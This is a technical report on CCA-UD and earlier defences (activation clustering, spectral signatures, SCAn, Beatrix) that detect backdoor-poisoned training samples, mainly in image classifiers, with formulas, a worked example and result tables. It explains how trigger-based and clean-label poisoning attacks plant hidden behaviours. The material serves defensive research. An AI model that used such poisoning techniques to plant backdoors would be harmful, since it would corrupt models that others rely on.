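# CCA-UD: detecting backdoor-poisoned training samples by clustering features and testing cluster centroids

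## Backdoor poisoning and two early ways of finding it in training data

CCA-UD is a method for finding training images that an attacker has altered to plant a hidden behaviour in an image classifier. Guo, Tondi and Barni (2023), three researchers at the University of Siena, described it in *Universal Detection of Backdoor Attacks via Density-based Clustering and Centroids Analysis* in January of that year, and *IEEE Transactions on Information Forensics and Security* published the paper in 2024. The method groups the images of each class by how the trained network represents them, then tests whether a group's average representation can make the network misclassify ordinary images. To explain the background to the grouping step, this section starts with two methods from 2018, activation clustering and spectral signatures.

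### Backdoor poisoning

An image classifier learns from labelled examples, so anyone who can add examples to its training set can teach it an extra behaviour. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) describes the standard example, a 2017 experiment on street signs. The attacker takes pictures of stop signs with a special sticker on them, labels the pictures as speed limit signs and adds them to the training data. A network trained on this data classifies ordinary signs correctly but classifies any stop sign with the sticker as a speed limit sign.

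The planted behaviour is called a backdoor, the sticker is its trigger, and "speed limit" is the target class. Samples the attacker altered are called poisoned, and the rest benign. An ordinary accuracy test does not reveal the backdoor, because the test images do not contain the trigger. Researchers therefore also report the attack success rate, which is the share of triggered test images from other classes that the network assigns to the target class.

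The sticker example is a corrupted-label attack, since the pictures show stop signs but are falsely labelled. In a clean-label attack, the attacker cannot change the labels, so he puts the sticker on genuine speed-limit signs with their correct labels. The network may still learn to treat the sticker as evidence for that class, and someone checking labels against pictures would find nothing wrong. Guo and colleagues note that clean-label attacks need more poisoned data to work.

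Some defences screen inputs once the model is in use, and others examine the network alone. The defender in this report has trained the network herself on data from outside, so she has both the trained network and the whole training set. After training, she looks for poisoned samples, removes them and trains again. She mostly examines the images' feature vectors rather than the images themselves. A deep network computes a list of numbers for an image at each layer, and the feature vector is the list at a late layer, which the network uses to make its final decision. Two images that look alike can have quite different feature vectors if the network classifies them for different reasons.

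Papers count poison in two ways. For CCA-UD, the poisoning ratio α is a share of the target class:

α = poisoned samples in the target class ÷ all samples in the target class

If an attacker adds 150 poisoned images to one class of a dataset with ten classes of 5,000 images each, the poisoned images make up 0.3% of the whole dataset (150 of 50,150) but about 3% of that class (150 of 5,150). The symbol α can refer to either share, depending on the paper. Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021), for example, used it for the share of the whole dataset in *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*. The share of the class matters for a detector that works through the data one class at a time.

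### Measuring a detector

A detector gives each sample or group of samples a score and flags whatever passes a threshold. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of poisoned samples it flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of benign samples it flags. When poisoned samples are rare, a detector with a small FPR can still flag more benign samples than poisoned ones. In the class of 5,150 images above, a detector with a TPR of 100% and an FPR of 5% would flag all 150 poisoned images and 250 of the 5,000 benign ones.

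Changing the threshold to raise the TPR usually raises the FPR too. The area under the curve of TPR against FPR over all thresholds (AUC) measures how well the scores rank poisoned samples above benign ones. An AUC of 1 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is chance. Even with a high AUC, the defender still has to choose a threshold without knowing which samples are poisoned.

### Activation clustering

Chen and colleagues observed that the network gives a poisoned stop sign and a real speed-limit sign the same label, but responds to features of a stop sign plus a sticker in the first and to features of speed-limit signs in the second. That difference should show in the network's activations, the outputs of its neurons.

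The defender first trains the network on the untrusted data. She then runs every training sample through it, records the activations of the last hidden layer and groups them by class. Each sample has many activations, and distances between points become less informative as the number of dimensions grows, so she reduces each sample's activations to 10 numbers with independent component analysis, a technique that re-expresses data as a mixture of statistically independent sources. (Six or fourteen numbers worked about as well.) Then she splits each class in two with k-means, an algorithm that places a fixed number of centres, here two, and assigns each point to the nearest. K-means was faster and more accurate than the other algorithms tested, which were Gaussian mixtures, affinity propagation and DBSCAN, the density-based algorithm that CCA-UD later adopted.

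K-means with two centres returns two clusters even if none of the data is poisoned, so the defender still has to decide whether the split indicates poisoning. The paper proposes three tests for this.

- **Relative size.** If 15% of a class is poison, one cluster should hold about 15% of it. Clean classes tended to split more evenly, though the worst of them split 70/30. The defender flags a cluster that is smaller than the largest share of poison she thinks possible.
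- **Silhouette score.** This number measures how well two clusters fit the data, by comparing each point's distance to its own cluster with its distance to the other one. A high score suggests two real groups, and the defender takes the smaller for poison. The authors suggest a threshold between 0.10 and 0.15.
- **Exclusionary reclassification.** The defender trains a new network without the suspect cluster and asks it to classify the samples she left out. Benign samples should mostly get their own label back, while poisoned stop signs should come back as stop signs. She divides the number that get their own label by the number that go to the most common other class, and treats the cluster as poisoned if the result is below 1.

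Exclusionary reclassification was judged the best of the three, and the results support this. Over ten classes, each in a poisoned and a clean version, the ratio was at most 0.13 for poisoned clusters and at least 3.5 for clean ones. Silhouette scores overlapped. Clean classes reached 0.11, while two poisoned classes scored only 0.10 and 0.09, and the warning-sign class scored 0.09 in both versions. The drawback of reclassification is that it requires another round of training.

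On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, poisoned samples stood out far more clearly in the trained network's activations than in the raw pixels. With 10% of each class poisoned, the two clusters of activations matched the division into poisoned and benign samples with 99.97% accuracy, compared with 58.6% for clusters of raw pixels. Accuracy overstates how well a detector works here, because flagging nothing would score 90%. The F1 score is a fairer measure because it combines the share of poisoned samples caught with the share of flags that are correct. It shows a wider gap, with 99.96% for activations and 15.8% for pixels.

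Chen and colleagues also tested the method on a class that k-means might split by digit instead of by whether samples were poisoned. They merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class and poisoned it with altered 4s, 5s and 6s. The method still separated the poisoned samples from the rest with 99.9% accuracy. Their explanation is that the network didn't need to learn the differences between 7s, 8s and 9s once they shared a label, but had learnt to distinguish all of them from 4s, 5s and 6s.

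These results are strong, but they cover a narrow range of conditions. The experiments poisoned between about 10% and 33% of a class, and every poisoned sample was mislabelled, so it had the features of some other class. The size and silhouette tests also treat the smaller cluster as the poisoned one, which is right only if less than half of the class is poisoned. Guo and colleagues point out that k-means works poorly on clusters of very unequal size, and their experiments show that activation clustering is less effective when poison is rare.

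### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, approached the same problem through robust statistics, the study of estimates that survive some corrupted data. They do not divide a class into groups. They look for the one direction in feature space along which the class varies most, and remove the samples that lie furthest out along it. The procedure is short:

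1. Train the network on the untrusted data and compute the feature vector R(x) of every image x in a class.
2. Subtract the class average R̄ from each vector.
3. Find the top singular vector v of the centred vectors, which is the direction of greatest variation.
4. Score each image by its squared projection on v, that is, ((R(x) − R̄) · v)².
5. Remove the images with the highest scores, 1.5 times as many as ε, the defender's upper bound on the amount of poison.

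The defender does this for every class, because she does not know which class is the target, and then retrains from scratch. The extra half in step 5 is a safety margin, but it also discards benign images. With a bound of 250 poisoned images per class in a ten-class dataset, she deletes 375 images from each class, or 3,750 in all, to remove at most 250 poisoned ones.

Why should v point towards the poison? Suppose the benign feature vectors of a class have one mean, the poisoned vectors have another, and neither group has a variance above σ² in any direction. Write Δ for the difference between the means and ε, now as a fraction, for the poisoned share of the class. Mixing the two groups adds variance along the line that joins their means, and the amount is ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖². If this is large next to σ², the direction of greatest variation lies close to that line, and the poisoned samples sit far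 out on it. Tran and colleagues prove that the method can separate the groups, with less than a fraction ε of each on the wrong side of some cut-off, whenever

‖Δ‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε

If 10% of the class is poisoned (ε = 0.10), the condition requires a squared distance between the means of at least 60σ², or a gap of about 7.7σ. At ε = 0.05, the required squared distance doubles to 120σ², or a gap of about 11σ. Rare poison is harder to find because the same gap contributes less to the overall variation, 0.09‖Δ‖² at 10% poison but only 0.0475‖Δ‖² at 5%. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and the authors call its constants somewhat arbitrary, so in practice the method may succeed with a smaller gap.

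Their experiments used CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs with 5,000 training images in each of ten classes. The attacker added 250 or 500 mislabelled images (5% or 10% of the class size) with a trigger of a few coloured pixels. In one case, where planes were labelled as birds, the poisoned images raised the largest singular value of the bird class by 35% and the second largest by only 8%, which is broadly consistent with the theory. After one round of removal, most runs had fewer than ten poisoned images left and many had none.

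The least successful removal involved 250 poisoned images in the bird class, of which 57 stayed in the training set. The attack worked on 74.2% of triggered test images before removal and 2.0% after retraining, compared with 1.2% for a network trained without poisoned images. The defence therefore succeeded despite missing nearly a quarter of the poisoned images, because the remaining 57 were too few to plant the backdoor again. The original attack was also weak by the paper's standard, which counts a backdoor as installed only at a success rate of about 90%. With 500 poisoned images and the same trigger, the attack was stronger but the poisoned images were easier to detect, and only seven were left after removal.

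The method as written requires the defender to know an upper bound on the amount of poison. She will leave poison in the data if she sets the bound too low and throw away good data if she sets it too high. The proof also requires ε to be below one half.

### What researchers do with the two methods now

Both methods are now standard baselines. In *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) class them as early filters for cleaning datasets and consider such filters effective against many mislabelled, patch-style attacks. They also describe SPECTRE (2021), a successor to spectral signatures. It estimates the mean and covariance of the clean data in a way that resists contamination, then rescales the features so that benign variation is equal in all directions. This makes the poisoned samples easier to detect.

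*Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (Le, Le-Cong and colleagues, 2025) keeps the original method but changes its settings. It tests the method on models that summarise computer code, using three kinds of trigger and poisoning 1%, 5% or 10% of the data. The usual settings in that field, which use ten singular vectors instead of one, were suboptimal in six of the nine scenarios. In one of those six, the attack succeeded every time with the usual settings and 4.3% of the time with the best ones. When 1% of the data was poisoned, the average attack success rate was 10.8% with ten or more vectors and 97.8% with three or fewer. At 5% and 10%, fewer vectors did slightly better, but the difference is well within the margin of error.

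Le and colleagues call it impractical to assume that a defender knows the poisoning rate, and replace it with a fixed percentage of data to remove. This only half solves the problem, since the best number of vectors depends on the poisoning rate too. Their other finding fits the case of the 57 birds. The share of poison caught was a poor guide to whether the backdoor survived retraining, and the share of clean samples among those the defender kept was a much better one. (What they call the "false positive rate" is the share of flagged samples that are clean, which is not the FPR defined above.)

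A third option is to combine the two methods. Tamang (2026), in *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection in Healthcare Imaging*, averages two numbers for each sample: its spectral rank within its class, and a flag that is 1 if the sample falls in the smaller of two clusters. To avoid false alarms on clean classes, the flag applies only when that cluster holds at most 35% of the class. On chest X-rays, the combined score reached an AUC of at least 0.996 at every poisoning rate, but clustering alone detected at least 99.5% of the poisoned samples, so it is unclear how much the fusion added.

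CIFAR-10 was another matter. With 10% of the dataset poisoned, clustering flagged nothing in any of five runs, the spectral score had an AUC of 0.545, and the backdoor worked on 97.2% of triggered images. The way of counting poison explains a good deal of this. If poison is a fraction p of the dataset, and the target class was a fraction q of it beforehand, then

α = p/(q + p)

With ten equal classes, q is 0.10, so poisoning 1% of the dataset makes α about 9%, poisoning 5% makes it 33%, and poisoning 10% makes it 50%. Only the last exceeds the 35% limit. Tamang suggests this is probably why clustering failed but doesn't explain why the spectral method did. The geometry suggests a reason. When half of a class is poisoned, the class average lies midway between the clean and poisoned groups, so both are equally far from it along v and their squared scores are similar. Clustering also flagged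 3% or more of the images in two of five runs on unpoisoned CIFAR-10.

Tamang also tried flagging only the samples on which both methods agreed. In the one run he reports in detail, this caught 61.7% of the poisoned samples, while clustering alone caught all of them. Neither approach flagged any clean samples. *SCRUB-FL* (Wehbi, Arisdakessian and colleagues, 2026) instead uses every sample that either method flags. It applies this to federated learning, in which many parties train a shared model without exchanging their data. Each party runs both methods on its own samples and trains a small generator to imitate the suspicious ones. After training, the central server uses the generators to make the model unlearn the trigger. The paper reports attack success rates as low as 3.88%, with accuracy on normal images above 91%. These figures are for the whole pipeline, so they don't show how well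 the two detection methods performed.

In *GradSentry*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) score each training sample separately instead of comparing samples with each other. They list both 2018 methods as forerunners and argue that clustering can fail when poisoned samples are either very scarce or in the majority. Their method, tested on language models, measures how evenly a sample's gradient (the change to the model that would best fit that sample) spreads over different directions. It caught every poisoned sample in all 16 main tests, but on one of the four datasets the F1 scores imply that more than four in ten of the samples it flagged were clean.

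The two older methods both assume feature separability, meaning that poisoned and benign samples of one class lie apart in feature space. Retuning or combining the methods does not remove this assumption, which does not always hold. In *Where Do Backdoors Live?* (2025), which applied activation clustering to speech models, the poisoned samples formed no apparent cluster under one of the attacks. *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (2025) likewise ties the success of activation clustering to explicit triggers, which leave distinct patterns in the activations. CCA-UD also depends on separability. It does not require poisoned samples to be a minority or their amount to have a known bound, but unlike activation clustering, it needs a small set of known-benign samples from every class.

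## How CCA-UD finds poisoned samples, step by step

The defender starts with the training set, the network she trained on it, and a benign reference set of known-benign samples from every class. She needs full access to the network because she reads its internal features and later alters them. CCA-UD splits each class into samples it marks as poisoned and samples it marks as benign. If nobody has tampered with the data, it should ideally mark every sample as benign.

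The method treats the network as two functions applied in sequence, where f₁ turns an image x into its feature vector f₁(x) and f₂ turns that vector into a class. Guo and colleagues assume that f₁ ends in a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, so a feature vector never has negative entries. The vector's length depends on the network, and was 128 numbers in their network for handwritten digits and 9,216 in the one for pictures of clothes.

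For each class i, the defender does the following:

1. Compute the feature vector of every training sample labelled i.
2. Compress each vector to two numbers with UMAP.
3. Group the resulting points with DBSCAN, and flag any point that belongs to no group.
4. For each group, average the original, uncompressed feature vectors and subtract the average of the benign reference samples of class i. The difference is the deviation vector β.
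5. Add β to the features of benign samples from all the other classes, and count how many of them the network now assigns to class i.
6. Flag the whole group if that share reaches a threshold.

### Clustering the samples of a class

Dense regions tend to disappear among vectors with hundreds or thousands of entries, so the defender first compresses the vectors with UMAP. McInnes and colleagues introduced this technique in *UMAP* (2018) for plotting data and preparing it for other algorithms. As *Machine Learning for Scientific Visualization* (2025) explains, UMAP links each point to its nearest neighbours in a weighted graph, then looks for a layout in fewer dimensions that keeps linked points close together. The layout need not be a linear projection, so UMAP can separate groups that would overlap in one.

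The DBSCAN algorithm then looks for dense regions among the points. CCA-UD sets its radius to 0.8 and its minimum number of points to 20. A point with at least 20 points within the radius, counting itself, is a core point. The algorithm picks a core point and puts everything within its radius into the same cluster. If some of those neighbours are core points too, it adds everything within their radius, and so on until the cluster stops growing. It then starts again from a core point it has not yet reached. Points outside the radius of every core point are outliers, and the defender flags them without further testing. With these settings, outliers make up less than 1% of a class.

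DBSCAN's minimum of 20 samples is fixed regardless of class size, so 100 poisoned samples that lie close together form a cluster whether the class has 500 benign samples or 5,000. K-means with two centres, by contrast, can often get a better fit by splitting the large benign group in half than by isolating a small poisoned one. DBSCAN also finds the number of clusters, so the defender doesn't have to assume that a class contains exactly one benign and one poisoned group. A poisoned group of fewer than 20 samples is still caught if it lies apart from everything else, because its members count as outliers.

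The settings matter a good deal. Guo (2023) varied them in a doctoral thesis, *Backdoor Attacks and Defences on Deep Neural Networks*, using handwritten digits poisoned with a small square of pixels and false labels. The table shows some results for the poisoned class, all with the minimum number of points set to 20.

| Dimensions after UMAP | Radius | Average number of clusters | Outliers | TPR | FPR |
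|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.4 | 9.7 | 0.3% | 100% | 4.6% |
| 2 | 0.8 | 6.2 | 0.0% | 100% | 5.0% |
| 2 | 10 | 1.0 | 0.0% | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 0.2 | 111.3 | 39.9% | 5.3% | 3.1% |
| 10 | 0.4 | 13.8 | 1.3% | 50.1% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 3 | 3.9 | 0.0% | 100% | 5.0% |

At a radius of 10, DBSCAN merges the whole class into one cluster, so CCA-UD can only flag everything or nothing. At a very small radius, the class breaks into fragments. The right radius also depends on the number of dimensions: ten dimensions with a radius of 3 worked as well as two dimensions with a radius of 0.8. Guo chose two dimensions because clustering them requires less computation.

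In the row with 39.9% outliers, flagging every outlier would make the TPR or the FPR at least 39.9%. Both are close to zero, so they evidently exclude outliers. This makes no difference at the recommended settings, which produce almost no outliers.

A defender could not repeat this tuning on her own data without knowing which samples were poisoned. She may not need to tune the settings, though, since Guo and colleagues used the same ones for every dataset, network and attack they tried. UMAP probably helps the same settings work across these cases, because it gives DBSCAN two numbers per sample, whatever the length of the original vectors.

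### Which layer to take the features from

Each layer of a network produces its own features, and researchers disagree on how much the choice of layer matters. Most detectors use the layer just before the fully connected layers, which turn features into class scores at the end of the network. Jebreel, Domingo-Ferrer and Li (2023) found in *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks by Layer-wise Feature Analysis* that this layer is not always the best choice.

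Researchers planted six kinds of backdoor in each of four combinations of dataset and network. At every layer, they computed the average feature vector of benign samples from the target class. They then compared the features of other samples with this average using cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. In the second half of the network, benign samples aligned with their class average at earlier layers than poisoned samples did, because the trigger had not yet taken effect there. The gap was widest at a layer they call the critical layer. Deeper in the network, the trigger took effect and the poisoned samples aligned with the average too. In a traffic sign network with a small patch as the trigger, the two kinds of sample were already similar at the last layer before the fully connected ones.

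The defender can look for the critical layer using only benign samples. She picks the layer in the second half of the network where the samples' similarity to their class average rises most. According to Jebreel and colleagues, the critical layer is very likely to be this one or one of the two before it. Their 2024 summary of the work, *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks by Layer-wise Feature Analysis (Extended Abstract)*, adds that other detectors can also benefit from choosing the layer this way.

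Guo and colleagues cite this finding but report that it does not apply to their method. With UMAP, they could distinguish poisoned samples from benign ones well at every layer, and CCA-UD performed about equally well whichever layer they used.

The two results are compatible because the groups measured separation differently. Jebreel and colleagues compared directions and drew their plots with principal component analysis, which keeps only the directions in which the data vary most. Poisoned samples can point in nearly the same direction as the class average and still be one another's nearest neighbours. UMAP is designed to preserve neighbours, which could explain why the clustering works at any layer. It does not explain why the centroid test would work at any layer, since that test does not use the compressed features.

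The main experiments on CCA-UD do little to settle this question, because they all used late layers, usually the one just before the fully connected layers. They included traffic signs, but with a different network and trigger from those in the example above.

### The centroid test

A cluster is not evidence of poisoning in itself, because benign classes can split too. Guo shows a class of photographs of one person that forms four clusters, all of them benign. CCA-UD therefore tests what the average of each cluster does to samples of other classes. For a cluster in class i:

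r̄ = average of f₁(x) over the samples x in the cluster

β = r̄ − average of f₁(x) over the benign reference samples of class i

The defender adds β to the feature vector of each benign reference sample from the other classes and lets the rest of the network classify the result. The misclassification ratio (MR) is the share that ends up in class i:

MR = (number of these samples for which f₂(ReLU(f₁(x) + β)) = i) ÷ (number of these samples)

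β can contain negative numbers, so adding it to a feature vector may push some entries below zero. The feature vectors of real images have no negative entries, so the ReLU resets these to zero. The test uses full-length feature vectors because f₂ cannot process the two-number versions from UMAP.

In a clean-label attack, poisoned samples have the ordinary features of class i plus those of the trigger. Subtracting the benign average of class i from the average of a poisoned cluster removes the ordinary features, so the difference β consists mainly of the trigger's features, which the network has learnt to associate with class i. Adding β to samples of other classes should therefore cause many of them to be classified as class i. For a benign cluster, β reflects only normal variation within the class, so it should be small and adding it should change the classification of almost no samples.

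In corrupted-label attacks, the poisoned samples also have the features of their original classes. According to Guo, if samples from many classes share a cluster, averaging tends to cancel their class features and reinforce their common trigger. If DBSCAN separates them by original class, β contains the trigger plus the difference between that class and the target class. Guo expects this β to cause misclassification too, because the network has learnt to associate the trigger with the target class.

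### Setting the threshold

The defender flags a cluster, with every sample in it, if

MR ≥ 1 − θ

where θ is a number between 0 and 1. Guo and colleagues write the rule with 1 − θ so that a higher θ means more flags, as in two of the methods they compare it with.

Choosing θ requires no poisoned samples. On benign data every flag is a false alarm, so the defender can measure the FPR of each class in the benign reference set and average over the classes. She then picks the value that brings this average closest to 5%:

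θ* = the θ that minimises |0.05 − average FPR on the benign reference set|

She may not be able to reach an FPR of exactly 5%, because CCA-UD flags whole clusters and so the FPR changes in jumps. With ten classes of one cluster each, for instance, the average FPR can be 0% or 10% but nothing in between.

This procedure produces high thresholds. Guo reports a θ of 0.95 for digits, traffic signs and clothes, and Guo and colleagues report 0.95 for faces and 0.98 for CIFAR-10. Because the rule uses 1 − θ, CCA-UD flags a cluster when just 5% of the benign samples from other classes switch to its class, or 2% on CIFAR-10. With 100 reference samples in each of ten classes, that would be 45 or 18 of the 900 samples from other classes.

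A threshold this low works only if benign clusters cause hardly any switches. The four clusters of the face class meet this condition, with misclassification ratios close to zero. But MR counts every sample that the network assigns to class i, including any it would have assigned there without β. If a network is inaccurate enough, these errors alone could push a benign cluster's MR past 2%. Setting θ on benign data gives some protection, because such errors would raise the FPR on that data and lead the defender to choose a lower θ.

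### A worked example

Suppose a network has three classes and four features, (x, y, w, z). Its scores for classes 1, 2 and 3 are x, y and w + 2z, and it chooses the class with the highest score. Typical benign samples are (10, 1, 1, 0) for class 1, (1, 10, 1, 0) for class 2 and (1, 1, 10, 0) for class 3. An attacker has planted a backdoor that targets class 3, and z is the feature that responds to the trigger.

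The defender examines the samples labelled as class 3. The table shows four clusters she might find. For each cluster, it lists the three class scores of a typical class 1 sample and a typical class 2 sample after she adds β and applies the ReLU.

| Cluster | Centroid | β | Class 1 sample | Class 2 sample | MR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean-label poison | (1, 1, 10, 8) | (0, 0, 0, 8) | 10, 1, 17: moves to class 3 | 1, 10, 17: moves to class 3 | 1 |
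| Benign sub-cluster | (2, 1, 9, 0) | (1, 0, −1, 0) | 11, 1, 0: stays | 2, 10, 0: stays | 0 |
| Corrupted-label poison from class 1 | (10, 1, 1, 8) | (9, 0, −9, 8) | 19, 1, 16: stays | 10, 10, 16: moves to class 3 | about ½ |
| Corrupted-label poison, half from class 1 and half from class 2 | (5.5, 5.5, 1, 8) | (4.5, 4.5, −9, 8) | 14.5, 5.5, 16: moves to class 3 | 5.5, 14.5, 16: moves to class 3 | 1 |

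For the clean-label cluster, the subtraction leaves only the trigger, and adding the resulting β to samples from other classes makes the model classify all of them as class 3. The benign sub-cluster differs slightly from the typical class 3 sample, but its β has no trigger component, so adding it changes none of the classifications.

Poison drawn only from class 1 is harder to detect. Its β contains both the trigger and 9 extra units of x, the feature that marks class 1. Adding β to a class 1 sample strengthens the evidence for class 1 so much that the trigger no longer changes the prediction. Class 2 samples still switch, so MR is about one half if the reference set has equal numbers from both classes. A rule that required most samples to switch could miss this cluster, but a 5% threshold easily catches it. In a problem with ten classes, only one of the other nine would resist the trigger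 for this reason, though a weaker trigger might fail on several of them. When the poison comes from both classes, each receives only 4.5 extra units of its own feature, and the trigger changes the prediction for samples from both.

The ReLU is also important, because without it MR would be zero for both corrupted-label clusters in the example. For the cluster from class 1, β lowers w by 9, since the poisoned samples lack the normal features of class 3. Without the ReLU, a class 2 sample would then have w = −8 and a class 3 score of −8 + 16 = 8, which is less than 10, so it would not move to class 3. The ReLU resets w to zero, which raises the score to 16.

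### Different kinds of trigger

The defender doesn't need to know what the trigger looks like, and never searches the images for a pattern or tries to remove one. A sticker, a faint gradient across the whole picture and a wave pattern look different, but each can produce a feature that the network uses as evidence for the target class, and β captures that feature. Guo and colleagues contrast this with cluster impurity, an earlier method that blurs the images in a cluster and checks whether their classification changes. Cluster impurity works only if blurring destroys the trigger and the poisoned images have false labels.

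Guo and colleagues extend the argument to attacks that warp each image slightly instead of adding a pattern to it. The changed pixels differ from image to image, but the network can learn to recognise the traces that warping leaves. These traces act as a shared feature that remains when the defender averages the cluster. Guo and colleagues concede that the features of such samples may vary more than those of samples with a fixed trigger. The argument also requires the network to respond to the altered images in some common way, so it does not cover every attack in which the trigger varies by image.

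An attacker might also use several triggers at once. In principle, samples with different triggers form separate clusters, and the defender tests every cluster, so she should find them all. Guo and colleagues tried an attack with three triggers on face recognition, but each trigger had a different target class. No class contained samples with different triggers, so the experiment did not test whether DBSCAN would separate them.

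## Results against different backdoor attacks

Guo and colleagues tested CCA-UD against ten combinations of task and attack, and compared it with four other detectors. It did well in every combination, but it was not always the best of the five, and on some tasks it flagged far more benign images than poisoned ones.

### Tasks and attacks

The most detailed results are for handwritten digits from MNIST, which has ten classes of 6,000 images. The network had four layers, and there were three attacks. One put a patch of 3×3 pixels on mislabelled digits, and another put the same patch on correctly labelled ones. The third used mislabelled digits and a ramp, which is a brightness gradient that rises from the left edge of the image to the right. The other four tasks used larger networks:

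- **Traffic signs** (16 classes of 1,200 images, ResNet18). The trigger was a wave pattern with six cycles across the image, on mislabelled signs.
- **Clothes** (ten classes of 6,000 images, AlexNet). The trigger was a ramp on correctly labelled images. It was more than six times as steep as the one on the digits and covered the full range of brightness, so it was very conspicuous.
- **CIFAR-10** (VGG19). All three attacks used false labels. One used the 3×3 patch. A source-specific attack used the same patch, but the backdoor worked only on images from one chosen class. The third attack warped each image slightly, always with the same settings. The attacker also added randomly warped images with correct labels, to teach the network to respond only to his own warp.
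- **Faces** (12 people with more than 2,600 images each, Inception-ResNet-v1). One attack put a 30×30 patch on mislabelled faces. The other was the attack with three triggers and three target classes.

For the digits, Guo and colleagues tried 16 values of α up to 0.55 and made each class the target in turn. For CIFAR-10 and the single-patch attack on faces, they used only five values and picked a target class at random.

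The paper's averages include an attack only if it succeeded on more than 90% of triggered test images and left accuracy on normal images within about one percentage point of a clean network's. This is reasonable because a backdoor that does not work does no harm, but an attack that works 80% of the time would still worry a defender, and the averages exclude it. The rule also makes some samples small. At the values of α listed for the clean-label attack on digits, the attack succeeded for only three to five of the ten target classes.

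### The rival methods

Activation clustering was one of the four rivals. The other three are more recent.

Cluster Impurity (2019), the blurring method mentioned earlier, groups the samples of a class with Gaussian mixtures. It flags a group if blurring changes the classification of enough of its images, because mislabelled images should return to their original classes once blurring removes the trigger. Guo used a filter that replaces each pixel with the average of a 5×5 square.

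*Demon in the Variant* (2019) introduced SCAn, which models each feature vector as the sum of a class identity and a variation, and assumes that the variation follows the same distribution in every class. SCAn estimates this distribution from benign samples, then tests whether each class is better fit by one group or two. If two fit better, it splits the class and labels the smaller group as poisoned. Benign samples amounting to as little as 1% of the training set were enough against attacks with up to eight triggers.

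Beatrix, from *The "Beatrix" Resurrections* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2022), measures how features vary together by multiplying the values of each pair to form a table called a Gram matrix. It uses benign samples to establish what the table normally looks like for each class, and flags inputs that deviate from it. Ma, Wang and colleagues designed the method to check inputs to a model already in use, and in particular to catch attacks in which every image gets its own trigger. Against such attacks it reached an F1 score of 91.1%, compared with 36.9% for the best earlier method.

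SCAn and Beatrix need a benign reference set, as CCA-UD does, but Cluster Impurity does not.

### Results by attack

The table gives averages over all values of α that Guo and colleagues tested, with the threshold set to aim for an FPR of 5%. The TPR and FPR are for CCA-UD in the target class. A dash marks an AUC that they published only as a graph.

| Task and trigger | Labels | TPR | FPR | AUC, CCA-UD | AUC, activation clustering | AUC, Cluster Impurity |
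|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, patch | False | 98.3% | 5.1% | 0.994 | 0.728 | 0.964 |
| Digits, ramp | False | 97.5% | 5.0% | 0.996 | 0.733 | 0.178 |
| Digits, patch | Correct | 96.6% | 5.0% | 0.981 | 0.785 | 0.488 |
| Traffic signs, wave | False | 96.5% | 5.8% | 0.993 | 0.897 | 0.958 |
| Clothes, steep ramp | Correct | 100% | 5.3% | 0.997 | 0.900 | 0.106 |
| CIFAR-10, three attacks together | False | 99.6% | 0.2% | – | – | – |
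| Faces, one patch | False | 98.8% | about 0% | – | – | – |
| Faces, three patches | False | 99.7% | about 0% | about 0.99 | about 0.99 | about 0.99 |

In every row, CCA-UD caught at least 96% of the poisoned samples on average, using the same clustering settings. The patch attack on mislabelled digits is the weakest evidence because Guo chose the settings using that attack. The other rows show that the settings also work for other triggers, networks and kinds of image.

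Cluster Impurity's performance depended heavily on the trigger. It did well against the patch on mislabelled digits and the wave on traffic signs, since a 5×5 filter removes both. Blurring leaves a smooth ramp almost unchanged, and the AUC there was 0.178, far below chance, because blurring changed the classification of benign digits more often than that of poisoned ones. The method also fails against clean-label attacks, because a correctly labelled image should keep its label even if the blur removes the trigger. Surprisingly, Guo found that Cluster Impurity still worked on faces, although a 5×5 filter cannot fully remove a 30×30 patch.

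On CIFAR-10, every method except activation clustering detected the ordinary patch easily. Activation clustering's AUC fell to 0.77 when few samples were poisoned. On the harder source-specific attack, all five methods worked well when α was at least 0.186, but the AUC of activation clustering and Beatrix fell to about 0.75 at lower values. The methods differed most on the warp, where CCA-UD had an AUC of about 1 at every α, Beatrix did well only when α was large, and SCAn did badly. Over all three attacks, CCA-UD detected 99.6% of the poisoned samples, SCAn 77.5%, and Beatrix 67.1%.

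Ma and colleagues had predicted that SCAn would have difficulty with triggers that vary by image. They argued that in such attacks the averages of poisoned and benign features lie closer together, and the features do not follow the bell-shaped distribution SCAn assumes. About 60% of the features they tested did not fit that distribution. But the attacks they had in mind generate a separate trigger for each image, which does not work on any other image. The warp in the CCA-UD experiments is a milder case because it distorts every image in the same way.

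### How the amount of poison matters

Averaging over α hides the values at which a method fails. The next table therefore shows TPR and AUC at six of the 16 α values for the patch on mislabelled digits.

| α | Activation clustering | Cluster Impurity | SCAn | Beatrix | CCA-UD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 0%, 0.563 | 32.4%, 0.876 | 20.7%, 0.810 | 86.8%, 0.934 | 90.8%, 0.949 |
| 0.050 | 9.9%, 0.628 | 58.1%, 0.977 | 69.6%, 0.987 | 96.7%, 0.992 | 98.9%, 0.994 |
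| 0.096 | 39.5%, 0.757 | 65.4%, 0.996 | 99.2%, 0.996 | 99.5%, 0.999 | 99.9%, 0.999 |
| 0.186 | 99.4%, 0.997 | 57.7%, 0.985 | 99.6%, 0.998 | 99.9%, 1.000 | 100%, 1.000 |
| 0.359 | 0%, 0.998 | 57.1%, 0.964 | 99.6%, 0.998 | 99.9%, 1.000 | 100%, 1.000 |
| 0.550 | 0%, 0.001 | 82.9%, 0.953 | 0.2%, 0.001 | 99.6%, 0.999 | 100%, 1.000 |

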